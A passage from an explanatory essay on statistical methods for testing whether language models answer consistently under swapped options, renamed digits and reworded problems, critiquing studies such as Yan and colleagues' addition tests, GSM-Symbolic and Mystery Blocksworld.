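Temperature 0 also makes some violations look more serious than they are. A model might choose a one-token answer, "report", with probability 51% in one wording and 49% in another. Temperature 0 turns this 2-point difference into a flip that recurs almost every time, although the model is still almost evenly split. Wang compared temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on a benchmark of programming questions and found about the same total noise at both, but at 0.8 most of it came from varying answers to the same question, while at 0.2 most came from differences between questions. A persistent violation at temperature 0 is therefore worth checking at a higher temperature, to see how far the probabilities moved.

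A low noise floor also doesn't mean that a model passes the symmetry test. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature 0. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a reliability above 0.95 on repeated questions, where 1 is perfect, but still strongly favored one position. For Qwen, the first answer's win rate was 19 percentage points away from 50%.

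### A lean toward one position

A swap test can help distinguish noise from position bias. If flips are pure noise, the model should choose the first-listed option both times about as often as it chooses the second-listed option both times. Position bias makes one of these outcomes more common.

Suppose a tester has 200 dilemmas, each with the options "report" and "stay silent", and asks each one once in both orders. The results might look like this:

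| | "Report" listed second: chose "report" | "Report" listed second: chose "stay silent" |
|---|---|---|
| **"Report" listed first: chose "report"** | 90 | 34 |
| **"Report" listed first: chose "stay silent"** | 6 | 70 |

The model gave the same verdict in both orders on 90 + 70 = 160 dilemmas and flipped on 40. In 34 of the flips it chose whichever option came first, and in 6 it chose whichever came second. The test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947 uses only these 40 pairs. If the model has no overall lean, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's statistic is the squared difference divided by the total:

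(34 − 6)² / (34 + 6) = 784 / 40 = 19.6

If a model has no lean, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time and reaches 19.6 about once in 100,000 tests. The tester can safely conclude that this model leans toward the first option. In the table, the model chose "report" in 124 dilemmas (62%) when that option came first and in 96 (48%) when it came second, a lean of 14 percentage points.

When there are few flips, different versions of the test can give different results. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example in which eight patients changed, seven in one direction and one in the other. The usual formula gives a p-value of 0.034, while an exact calculation that treats each change as a fair coin toss gives 0.070. Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability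 of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value and gives 0.039 here. Its false alarm rate never exceeded the nominal 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined, whereas the exact test was so conservative that it often missed real differences.

McNemar's test does not show whether 40 flips are more than the noise floor would produce. A split of 20 to 20 would give a statistic of zero whether the model chose at random on some dilemmas or reliably favored the first option in medical dilemmas and the second in family ones. In Zarei and colleagues' results, with the article placed first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary both times in 627 pairs and the second both times in 12, for a statistic of about 592. With the summaries placed first, GPT-OSS-120b had 136 flips toward the first summary and 148 toward the second, for a statistic of 0.5. That is no detectable lean, but we can't tell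 from the split alone whether order influenced any of the 284 flips.

(The 592 is somewhat inflated, because the 1,200 pairs came from only 200 articles and so were not independent. With a split this lopsided, it hardly matters. DeepSeek's lean also reversed when the article came last, which fits a wider pattern: in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article.)

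To find out whether the swap matters, the tester can ask the original version again. If order has no effect on any dilemma, the repeated answer and the swapped answer are equally likely to be the one that differs from the other two. Suppose that only the swapped answer differs on 36 dilemmas and only the repeated answer differs on 6. McNemar's formula then gives (36 − 6)² / 42 = 21.4, which is strong evidence that order matters, whichever way it shifts the answer on each dilemma. Repeating the swapped version too guards against unequal floors.

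Counting flips is a poor substitute for testing whether they lean in one direction. If order moved the probability of "report" by 14 points in every dilemma, the flip rate would exceed the average noise floor by only 0.14², or about 2 points. That is four extra flips in 200, which is too few to notice, whereas a 34-to-6 split in the direction of the flips is obvious.

Physicists have a more general method for cases where nobody knows what kind of violation to look for. Tombs and Lester (2021), in *Asking 'which is real?' to refute symmetries*, train a program to tell real data from transformed copies. If the symmetry holds, the program can do no better than chance on new data, so reliably beating chance refutes the symmetry. A similar program could learn to infer the order of the options from a model's answers, and might find the split between medical and family dilemmas without being told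 to look for it. It would need a lot of data, since Tombs and Lester used 5,000 points for training and 5,000 for testing in their examples. A program that fails may also have missed a real violation.

### When nothing flips

A test with no violations also leaves some uncertainty. If the true violation rate is v, the chance of seeing none in n independent pairs is (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for v gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no violations in 200 pairs, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.5%.

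Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and said it works for n above 30. Zarei and colleagues apply the same reasoning to judges. In one setting, they found no circular rankings (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) among 117 sets of three summaries, but note that the true rate could still be near 2.5%.

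For two-digit sums, testing 300 randomly chosen swap pairs without finding a violation would give an upper limit of 1% on the violation rate. That still allows for about 50 bad pairs among the 4,950, so a case table with a few false entries could pass. The tester could run all 4,950 pairs of sums, but nobody can test every pair of moral dilemmas.

This limit assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten rewordings each of 20 dilemmas make 200 pairs, but if a model that handles one rewording of a dilemma tends to handle them all, the test is closer to 20 independent pairs than to 200, and the limit could be nearly 15%. The limit also applies only to questions like those in the sample, so finding no violations on short dilemmas is little evidence about long ones.

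### What to report

A reader can interpret a flip rate if the report gives:

- the number of separate questions, and how many pairs came from each
- the rule for deciding that two answers are the same
- the noise floor for both versions of the questions, under the same settings as the main test
- the number of repeats and the definition of a persistent violation
- the model version, the temperature and whether the model reasoned before answering
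- the number of flips toward each position, if the options changed places
- the number of flips from right to wrong, from wrong to right and between wrong answers, if there is an answer key
- the 3/n limit, if there were no violations

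## Addition: swapping the numbers and replacing the digits

Yan and colleagues published their tests of addition in 2025, mostly on models from 2024 and early 2025. They read systematic violations of commutativity as evidence that a model doesn't understand addition, and concluded that current models add by matching patterns and have not learned the rule. Their published numbers let a reader compare the violations with what random errors would produce, which is especially important for the swap test.

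### One hundred thousand sums

Yan and colleagues generated 100,000 sums of two whole numbers below 2⁶⁴, a 20-digit number. The set covers all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and a sample of pairs of longer numbers. It includes B+A for every A+B, which makes 50,000 pairs of sums. Yan and colleagues also rewrote some of the sums using ten codes that replace each digit with an arbitrary symbol. Their main results cover 12 models.

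In their view, a model that has grasped addition gives the same answer when the two numbers are swapped and is just as accurate when new symbols replace the digits. Its accuracy also never rises as the numbers get longer, because each extra column is another chance to make a mistake.

For ordinary sums, the prompt included instructions to think step by step and then put the final answer in a box. Most models answered each question ten times at temperature 0.7. To save money, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and a few others were tested on only a tenth of the questions, once each.

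### What the swapped sums show

Yan and colleagues report that some small models broke commutativity, giving different answers to a + b and b + a, in about 20% of pairs. They ran this test on seven Llama and Qwen models, but not on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 99.81% of ordinary sums right. At that accuracy, it could have broken commutativity in at most 0.4% of pairs.

At temperature 0, Qwen2.5-7B got one order right and the other wrong in 7,442 of the 50,000 pairs, or 14.9%. Its accuracy was 83%, so if its errors on the two orders were independent, the chance of getting A+B right and B+A wrong would be 0.83 × 0.17 = 14.1%. The swap test therefore found about as many violations as we would expect from the accuracy alone.

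A case table with separate entries for A+B and B+A would produce that figure if 17% of its entries were wrong. So would a model that follows the rules of column addition but slips on 17% of sums. The result does count against a model that makes the same errors in both orders, such as a table with one entry per unordered pair.

The match between 14.9% and 14.1% is less exact than it looks. The accuracy was measured at temperature 0.7 and the violations at temperature 0, so the two figures describe different samples. Accuracy also varies with length, from 99.6% on two-digit numbers to 51.5% on 19-digit ones, and this variation lowers the baseline. For example, if every length counted equally, Qwen's average accuracy would be about 80%, and the baseline would be 14% instead of 16%.

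A bigger problem is that the paper defines a violation in two ways. The caption of its table defines it as a pair where A+B is right and B+A is wrong, but the text adds "or vice versa". Under the text's definition, independent errors would produce violations in 28.2% of pairs, so Qwen's 14.9% would be about half the expected rate and would mean that its errors in the two orders tend to coincide. Under the caption's definition, 14.9% is slightly more than independent errors would produce.

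The persistent violations are better evidence. At temperature 0.7, Qwen2.5-7B had 151 pairs (0.3%) that counted as violations in all ten attempts. Chance can't explain them. Even if the model had a 50% chance of getting each sum right, it would get all ten attempts right in one order and all ten wrong in the other on about one pair in a million. Under the looser definition, where the successful order can change between attempts, chance could account for 49 pairs at most. So order does affect this model's answers, but on about one-fiftieth as many pairs as the temperature 0 figure suggests.

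Even at temperature 0, many violations did not occur on every attempt. Of the 7,442 that occurred in at least five of the ten attempts, only 3,402 occurred in all ten.

The paper's text makes the persistent violations look more evenly spread than they were. It reports 52 pairs at temperature 0.7, a figure that is not in the table but matches the average for the three smallest models, which had 1, 6 and 151. The text also reports no persistent violations for the Llama models with new symbols, but the table lists between 20 and 81 for the three largest.

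Larger Llama models had more persistent violations on ordinary sums than smaller ones: Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771 and Llama 3 8B had one. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models don't understand arithmetic more deeply. But by the caption's definition, a pair counts as persistent only if the model gets ten right answers in one order. An erratic model will rarely do that, and Llama 3 8B got only 33% of sums right. The count may therefore reflect how steady a model's answers are as much as whether it treats the two orders alike.

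A model that adds by columns could also break the symmetry systematically. In 2026, Bie and colleagues found that many errors in newer models came from misalignment, in which the model shifts one number sideways before adding. For example, it might treat 555,555 + 123,456 as 5,555,550 + 123,456 and answer 5,679,006. In every model except GPT-5, the shift nearly always made the first number too large relative to the second. If the same slip occurred after a swap, the model would compute 1,234,560 + 555,555 and answer 1,790,115. Bie and colleagues didn't test swapped pairs, so this is a prediction, but it shows how a model with a faulty column procedure could give two different wrong answers without having stored either sum.

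### Sums written in new symbols

The fall in accuracy under new symbols is the most striking result of the 2025 study:

| Model | Ordinary digits | New symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81% | 7.51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 99.16% | 55.99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92% | 16.14% |
| GPT-4o | 93.39% | 9.59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.00% | 0.58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.34% | 0.57% |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 53.23% | 10.97% |

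The abstract says accuracy drops to 7.5% or less, which is true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not of several other models in the table.

In the prompt that Yan and colleagues published, the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for the digits 0 to 9, but the models aren't told this. The prompt contains an addition table with entries such as v + v = du (5 + 5 = 10), instructions for carrying, and two worked examples. A model that has learned column addition could in principle follow all this.

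Addition with letters in place of digits is still much harder than ordinary addition. The table has 55 entries and lists each pair in one order only, so the model has to use commutativity to find v + e under e + v. Carrying also takes more work. To add c, a and a carried d, the model looks up c + a = dd and then has to add another d to a two-letter result. A person who adds well would make mistakes on a 20-column sum of this kind.

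If the model follows the procedure but sometimes gets a column wrong, its accuracy should shrink by a constant factor with each extra column. Qwen2.5-7B's results, which the paper breaks down by length, fit this pattern closely. The last column of the table below shows the accuracy of a model that gets each column of digits right 75% of the time, averaged over the lengths in each row.

| Digits in each number | Reported accuracy | Prediction at 75% per column |
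|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| 4–6 | 24.3% | 24.4% |
| 7–9 | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| 10–12 | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| 13–16 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 18–20 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

On these figures, Qwen seems to work through the columns and get one column in four wrong. But another table in the same paper shows its accuracy falling from 29% on numbers of 1–3 digits to 0.07% on 4–6 digits, far more steeply than a constant error rate per column would produce. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the evidence that Qwen adds column by column is only suggestive.

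Models did much better on an easier version of the test. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits, the plus sign and the equals sign with meaningless strings of letters. GPT-4o still got 94% of the sums right and DeepSeek-V3 got 100%, compared with about 10% and 16% in the study by Yan and colleagues. The numbers were shorter, with three to five digits, and there were only five different sums, which each model answered ten times. The prompt also included a dictionary that said which string stood for which digit, and the researchers accepted answers in ordinary digits. A model could therefore translate the sum into digits and add as usual, without translating the answer back.

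Both tests replace the digits, but they measure different abilities. De Leeuw and colleagues tested whether a model can decode a sum and then add, while Yan and colleagues tested whether it can carry out the addition procedure in an unfamiliar notation. A model could fail the second test and still have a rule that works on ordinary digits.

Familiar meanings also lower accuracy. When De Leeuw and colleagues used words that together formed a question, such as "what is the capital of France", GPT-4o's accuracy on the same five sums fell to 40%, although it always attempted the addition. DeepSeek-R1 also fell to 40%, and sometimes answered the question instead. OpenAI's o1 still got 94% right. Yan and colleagues found a larger drop when they replaced digits with other digits. On numbers of 1–3 digits, Qwen2.5-7B got 55% right with letters but 1.3% with swapped digits. Memorized sums could cause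 this interference, but so could simply reading a 7 as seven.

A more natural test uses digits from real writing systems. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, wrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 other numeral scripts, such as Devanagari, Thai and Tamil, and left the rest of the prompt in English. Accuracy fell by about 66–87% on average for the four large models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

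The study also tested the decoding step separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly translated 92% of numbers into ordinary digits, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translated 89%. The models could usually read the numerals and add ordinary numbers, but they often failed when a question required both. Naming the script didn't help, but writing the word for the operation in a matching language did, and a list showing which numeral stood for which digit helped most. It seems the models often had the necessary skills but failed to combine them unless the prompt made the link explicit.

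### Models that reason at length

Models trained to write out long reasoning generally lost less accuracy in the study by Yan and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept more than half of its accuracy. The distilled Llama 8B, trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, fell from 45.54% to 39.55% on digit addition, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B fell from 20.38% to 0.10%.

For those last figures, Yan and colleagues had another model, Phi-4, read each solution and judge whether the digits in each column were added correctly, rather than whether the final answer was right. The distilled model's final-answer accuracy still fell from 53.23% to 10.97%. Phi-4 may have been a harsh or unreliable judge, because it approved the digit addition in only 82% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ordinary solutions, even though nearly all of Claude's final answers were right.

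Even so, the gap between the two Llama models makes it doubtful that the symbol test measures only whether a model has the rule. Training on long reasoning may have taught the distilled model the rule, or it may have taught the model to write down enough steps to apply a rule it already had. The results don't distinguish these possibilities. Reasoning also didn't always help much. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 10.81% with new symbols, compared with 9.25% for the ordinary version.

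### Accuracy that rises with length

Yan and colleagues describe a "drop-rebound" pattern, in which accuracy falls for numbers of 4–6 digits and recovers for 8–10 digits. They argue that a single procedure can't produce this, and that models must be using different shortcuts for different lengths.

Their results for Qwen2.5-7B, however, show hardly any rebound at those lengths. Its accuracy falls steadily from 99.6% at two digits to 79.2% at nine, stays near 79% until 13 digits and then falls again. The only large rise is from 51.5% at 19 digits to 57.7% at 20. The choice of numbers may explain part of that rise. Because 2⁶⁴ is about 18.4 quintillion, every 20-digit number below it starts with a 1, so the first column of these sums is always 1+1, plus at most a carry.

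Newer models show irregularities. Bie and colleagues found in 2026 that GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, especially for long numbers. Its tokenizer splits numbers into three-digit tokens and puts any leftover digits in a shorter token at the end. A model could follow the same procedure for every number and still have more trouble lining up numbers that end in a shorter token.

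Another experiment, in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), supports the explanation that Yan and colleagues prefer. Gemini Pro's accuracy varied erratically with length, unlike that of Gemini Flash and DeepSeek. When the prompt made Gemini Pro break the numbers into lists of digits and follow one set procedure, its accuracy fitted the same smooth curve as the others'. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro may use different algorithms for different lengths. That would violate Yan and colleagues' condition, but a model that switches between several valid algorithms is very different from a table of cases.

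### Teaching the rule

Yan and colleagues first tried to teach models the rule by explaining column addition in the prompt, with worked examples. This usually made results worse. Phi-4 judged the carrying correct in 74% of Qwen2.5-7B's ordinary solutions, but in only 38–55% when the prompt explained the rule. When the prompt instead asked Qwen to first explain addition in its own words, the figure was 72%. Yan and colleagues conclude that models struggle to apply abstract rules. Another possible explanation is that the instructions replaced a method that worked for the model with one that suited it less.

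They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, training it further on this task alone. They compared training on correct solutions with preference training, which uses pairs of right and wrong answers to teach the model to favor the right one.

| Further training | Ordinary digits | New symbols |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 0.58% |
| Correct solutions, ordinary digits | 97.17% | 0.00% |
| Preferences, ordinary digits | 95.32% | 0.37% |
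| Correct solutions, new symbols | 0.00% | 30.66% |
| Preferences, new symbols | 50.73% | 24.10% |

Training Qwen on ordinary digits made it much better at adding them but did not help it add numbers written in symbols. Yan and colleagues say that preference training carried over better, but the model scored only 0.37% on symbols after that training, below the 0.58% it scored with no extra training. This is some of their best evidence that the models' skill is tied to familiar digits.

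The 0.00% score on ordinary digits after training on symbols is less informative. A model that had partly forgotten how to add would probably still get some one-digit sums right, so a score of zero suggests that the training may have changed how the model writes its answers, for example by making it reply in letters.

Training on symbols also worked only for short numbers. The model trained on correct solutions got 97% of sums right with numbers of 1–3 digits, 69% with 4–6 and 1% with 10–12. If it had the same error rate in every column, its 97% accuracy on the shortest numbers would mean more than 80% accuracy on numbers of 10–12 digits. What it learned therefore didn't work for numbers of any length, as column addition does.

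### Base 9 is a different kind of change

Replacing the digits changes only how the facts of addition are written, while changing the base keeps the familiar digits but changes some of the facts. Base 9 has no digit 9, and a column carries when its sum reaches nine. The sum 27+35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, because 7+5 makes twelve, which is one nine with three left over. Of the 81 pairs of digits from 0 to 8, 36 have a sum that is written differently in base 9.

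Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used this change in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which compared language models on familiar tasks and unfamiliar variants. GPT-4 and the other models they tested were much worse at adding two-digit numbers in base 9 than in base 10. The researchers also asked the models simple questions about counting in base 9 to check that they understood what a base was.

The right answer changes with the base, so this is not an invariance test. It is closer to a set of control items, which detect a model that adds in base 10 despite the instruction. Such a model would still get about 24% of two-digit sums right, because those sums need no carry in either base. But a model could do column addition perfectly in base 10 and still fail in base 9, as could a person who has only used base 10. Failure shows that the model's procedure is tied to base 10, not that it has no procedure.

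Success in base 9 is stronger evidence of a learned rule, because ordinary text contains few base-9 sums for a model to memorize. Later studies used base 7, which raises the same issues. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on sums in bases 7 and 10, with 32 attempts at each problem. The base-7 prompt stated the carrying rule. In base 10, every model solved every addition problem at least once, with numbers of up to ten digits.

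The smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, got 4 of 50 three-digit sums in base 7 right on the first attempt and solved 49 of the 50 within 32 attempts. If it had the same 8% chance on every attempt at every sum, we would expect it to solve about 93% of them, so its successes seem to have been spread across the problems rather than limited to a few memorized sums. Blind guessing would solve only about 5% in 32 attempts, because there are almost 600 possible answers. The model apparently had a method that could work on almost any of these sums, but it usually made a mistake along the way.

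In *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025), a specially trained model correctly adds 3304461 and 1555230 in base 7 to get 5163021. In each column it adds the digits in base 10 and then converts the sum to base 7, as in "6 + 3 = 9. In base-7, 9 is 12". The paper takes this as evidence that the model has acquired the underlying algorithm. One worked example can't establish that, but the steps do show the model using a base-10 table of digit sums as part of a more general rule.

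### Learning the symmetry first

Chang, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, take nearly the opposite view from Yan and colleagues. They propose that models learn arithmetic by learning its algebraic structure, in particular commutativity and the fact that adding zero changes nothing. Models are given only strings of symbols, but these regularities appear in how questions are paired with answers.

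To test this, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from scratch on six-number sums that wrap around at 7, 11 or 13. In the commutativity test, the model had seen each sum in one order during training and had to solve it in other orders. With enough training examples, it got more than 99% of the unseen orderings right. The training data also included operations where order matters, so the model couldn't succeed by ignoring order everywhere.

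The model might have been adding the numbers, so Chang and colleagues invented an operation that addition couldn't solve. They assigned a random answer to each collection of numbers and kept that answer for every ordering. The model again learned to handle unseen orderings with more than 99% accuracy, and it did no better on real addition. They conclude that it had learned the symmetry and was not calculating.

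This shows that language models can learn commutativity from examples and apply it to orderings they have not seen. It is weaker evidence that they learn arithmetic this way. For the invented operation, the model could only know an answer by remembering it from another ordering, so it had a table of cases and applied commutativity to it. If it did the same for real addition, as Chang and colleagues think, it could pass every swap test without being able to add a new collection of numbers.

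The two studies are compatible because they trained and tested on different material. Chang and colleagues' model saw thousands of reordered sums built from at most 13 different numbers, while a commercial model is unlikely to see a given pair of 15-digit numbers in either order. For sums that long, a model can't get the swapped answer by recalling the original, so it has to work out both.

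## Word problems and puzzles: new names, new numbers, new order

Unlike most long sums, the word problems researchers use in tests may well have been in a model's training data. GSM8K, a popular set of about 8,800 grade-school problems, has been public since 2021. A model that gets one of them right may have worked out the answer or remembered it. Template tests are meant to distinguish these two cases by turning each problem into many versions.

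### One problem, many versions

Here is a GSM8K problem in simplified wording, with the parts that a template can change in italics:

> *Sophie* has *62* toys: *31* building blocks, *8* stuffed animals, *9* stacking rings and some bouncy balls. How many bouncy balls does she have?

The answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. A second version might be:

> *Omar* has *260* toys: *48* building blocks, *27* stuffed animals, *65* stacking rings and some bouncy balls. How many bouncy balls does he have?

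The same formula now gives 120.

Changing only the name, or only the format of a number, is a strict symmetry because the answer must stay 14. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) tests both changes, with 341 pairs of GSM8K problems that differ in their names and 336 that differ in details such as "$5" and "5 dollars". Changing the numbers creates a new problem that follows the same rule but may be harder. Adding a sentence tests whether the model can identify what is relevant. Changing the order of the sentences keeps the information but can make the problem harder to follow.

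### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from 100 GSM8K problems and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, which saw eight solved examples and then wrote out their steps, nearly always at temperature 0. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
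|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Accuracy stayed close to the original score when only the names changed, and fell further when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that names had any effect, because they wouldn't expect one in a pupil who understood the mathematics. They hypothesized that current models were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data.

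They also suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data, which would explain a drop without the stronger hypothesis. A model that could solve 79 of the 100 problems with a sound rule and had memorized the answers to 8 more would score 87% on the originals and 79% on the new versions.

### The statistical objections

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts) challenged both the drop and the emphasis on how much scores varied between the 50 sets of problems. If a model gets 79% of questions right and all of them are equally hard for it, chance alone gives its score on 100 questions a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. Gemma2-9b's scores had a standard deviation of only 3.0 points. By the variance formula used earlier for noise floors, roughly half of the variance came from some problems being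 harder than others and half from different versions of the same problem, which is about what Wang's rule of thumb predicts for ordinary benchmarks.

Ivanova and colleagues found no significant difference between scores on the original and new problems for 21 of the 25 models. Three of the others did worse on the new problems and one, Llama3-8b, did better. Two of those four results look doubtful because the table in *GSM-Symbolic* seems likely to contain a copying error. It gives Llama3-8b exactly the same score and spread on the new problems as Llama3-8b-instruct, although their scores on the originals are 13 points apart. Gemma-7b and its instruction-trained version also share their figures.

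A drop that isn't statistically significant can still be real. With only 100 original problems, a score of 87% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the test could easily miss a 6-point drop. When Ivanova and colleagues analyzed seven models from different families together, they found some evidence of a decline (p = 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest).

They also noticed that the new problems had larger numbers. The template for the toy problem allows totals from 100 to 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it can't produce the original problem, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. They used a separate test of addition to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this problem right 86.6% of the time with smaller numbers and 82.1% with the template's numbers. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For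 Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results would not be significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but replied that the two sides had different ideas of reasoning. In their view, someone who truly understands a question gets it right every time, so a model that solves the original should always solve the version with new names. Gemma2-9b did not always do so. Their standard is a fair definition of an ideal reasoner, but a model that follows the rule and makes occasional mistakes would also fail it.

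*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found more drops, using a more sensitive statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change, when chance alone would produce about one. The researchers confirmed that the new problems contained larger numbers, and after they accounted for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

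Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the solved examples in the prompt to find out why the eight models had trouble. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote Python code and a computer did the calculations, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the prompt made it list the given quantities first, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

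Other figures in *GSM-Symbolic* support them for Gemma-2-9b. In its written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. For a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 8.

### Five small kiwis

Accuracy dropped most when a clause that should make no difference was added to the problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

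Ivanova and colleagues agreed that this drop was significant for every model. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause usually didn't help, although a few weaker models improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding what the statements mean.

The objection here is that some of the added clauses may not be irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on LessWrong, repeated the tests in March 2026 on two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and on GPT-4o. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released its clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. The models' accuracy again fell sharply. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. On those problems, the models' accuracy fell by 0–2 points, which is indistinguishable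 from no drop.

GPT-4o, one of the models that failed in 2024, also did well on the 117 problems, so better models can't be the whole explanation. The post argues that the models had reasonably assumed a detail was there for a reason. That seems plausible for some clauses, such as one saying that three of a basketball player's baskets were later reclassified as two-pointers. But the check also threw out "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which a careful reader should ignore when the question asks about today's price. A second AI checker kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and accuracy still didn't fall measurably. However, both checkers were language models and may have rejected the clauses that mislead language models, so human readers would be a better check.

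### Statements in a new order

*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of rule order using logic problems made of invented words. Each problem lists facts such as "Alice is duve" and rules such as "If duve, then dax", and the model has to prove a conclusion step by step. The rules appear in the order the proof uses them, in the reverse order, or in one of three mixtures. The order doesn't affect what follows from the rules.

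Changing the order of the rules lowered the models' accuracy. On proofs that needed 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo succeeded 96.5% of the time with the rules in proof order and 76–84.5% of the time with the other orders. Google's PaLM 2-L fell from 88% to 57.5% when the order was reversed. Adding rules that the proof didn't need made the effect larger. The most common mistake was to invent a fact. Chen and colleagues explain that models tend to use the rules in the order they appear, so when the next rule doesn't apply yet, they may make up the facts it requires.

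This clearly violates a provable symmetry, but a case table explains it poorly. The problems use invented words, as in "Alice is duve", so there were no published proofs to memorize, yet GPT-4-turbo found nearly all the proofs when the premises were in proof order. A procedure that reads the premises from left to right and seldom returns to earlier ones would explain both results. Chen and colleagues point out that people also prefer premises in proof order, though order affects them less.

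Reordering the sentences in 220 GSM8K problems lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 94.1% to 85.0% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it into $5 bills, ending up with 240 of them. When the sentence about losing 10 bills "while getting home" came near the end, all four models tested got the problem wrong. GPT-4-turbo, for example, subtracted the 10 bills last and answered 290.

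These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary reordering. To save work, Chen and colleagues had a program try different orders until a model failed, and used that order if it didn't change the correct answer. Most of the problems have five sentences, and the last one stayed in place, which leaves 23 alternative orders. A model that got 10% of versions wrong at random, whatever the order, would fail at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time. The search can't explain the whole drop, because all four models did worse, but it makes the problems closer to a set of difficult cases than to a random sample.

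### Blocks with strange names

Planning puzzles allow a stricter kind of renaming. In Blocksworld, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks using four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues included these puzzles in their benchmark *PlanBench* (2022) and also made a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of actions and relations with unrelated words. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that "pick up" might become "attack", and "block A is on block B" might become "A craves B". The prompt states what each action requires and does, so every solution to the renamed puzzle still works when the original names are restored.

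The best standard language model in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary puzzles, but models of this type had solved only a few percent of the renamed ones. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles, 52.8% of the Mystery puzzles and 37.3% of the puzzles whose names were random strings. A conventional planning program solves all of them. The Mystery words were public by then, which may be one reason o1-preview did better on them than on random strings.

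Renaming gives a model more to keep track of, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model has no method. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in the same 40 puzzles. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 67.5% with no terms renamed, 47.5% with half renamed and 40% with all renamed. A model that could only recall puzzles it had seen should have done much worse than 40% on the fully renamed puzzles.

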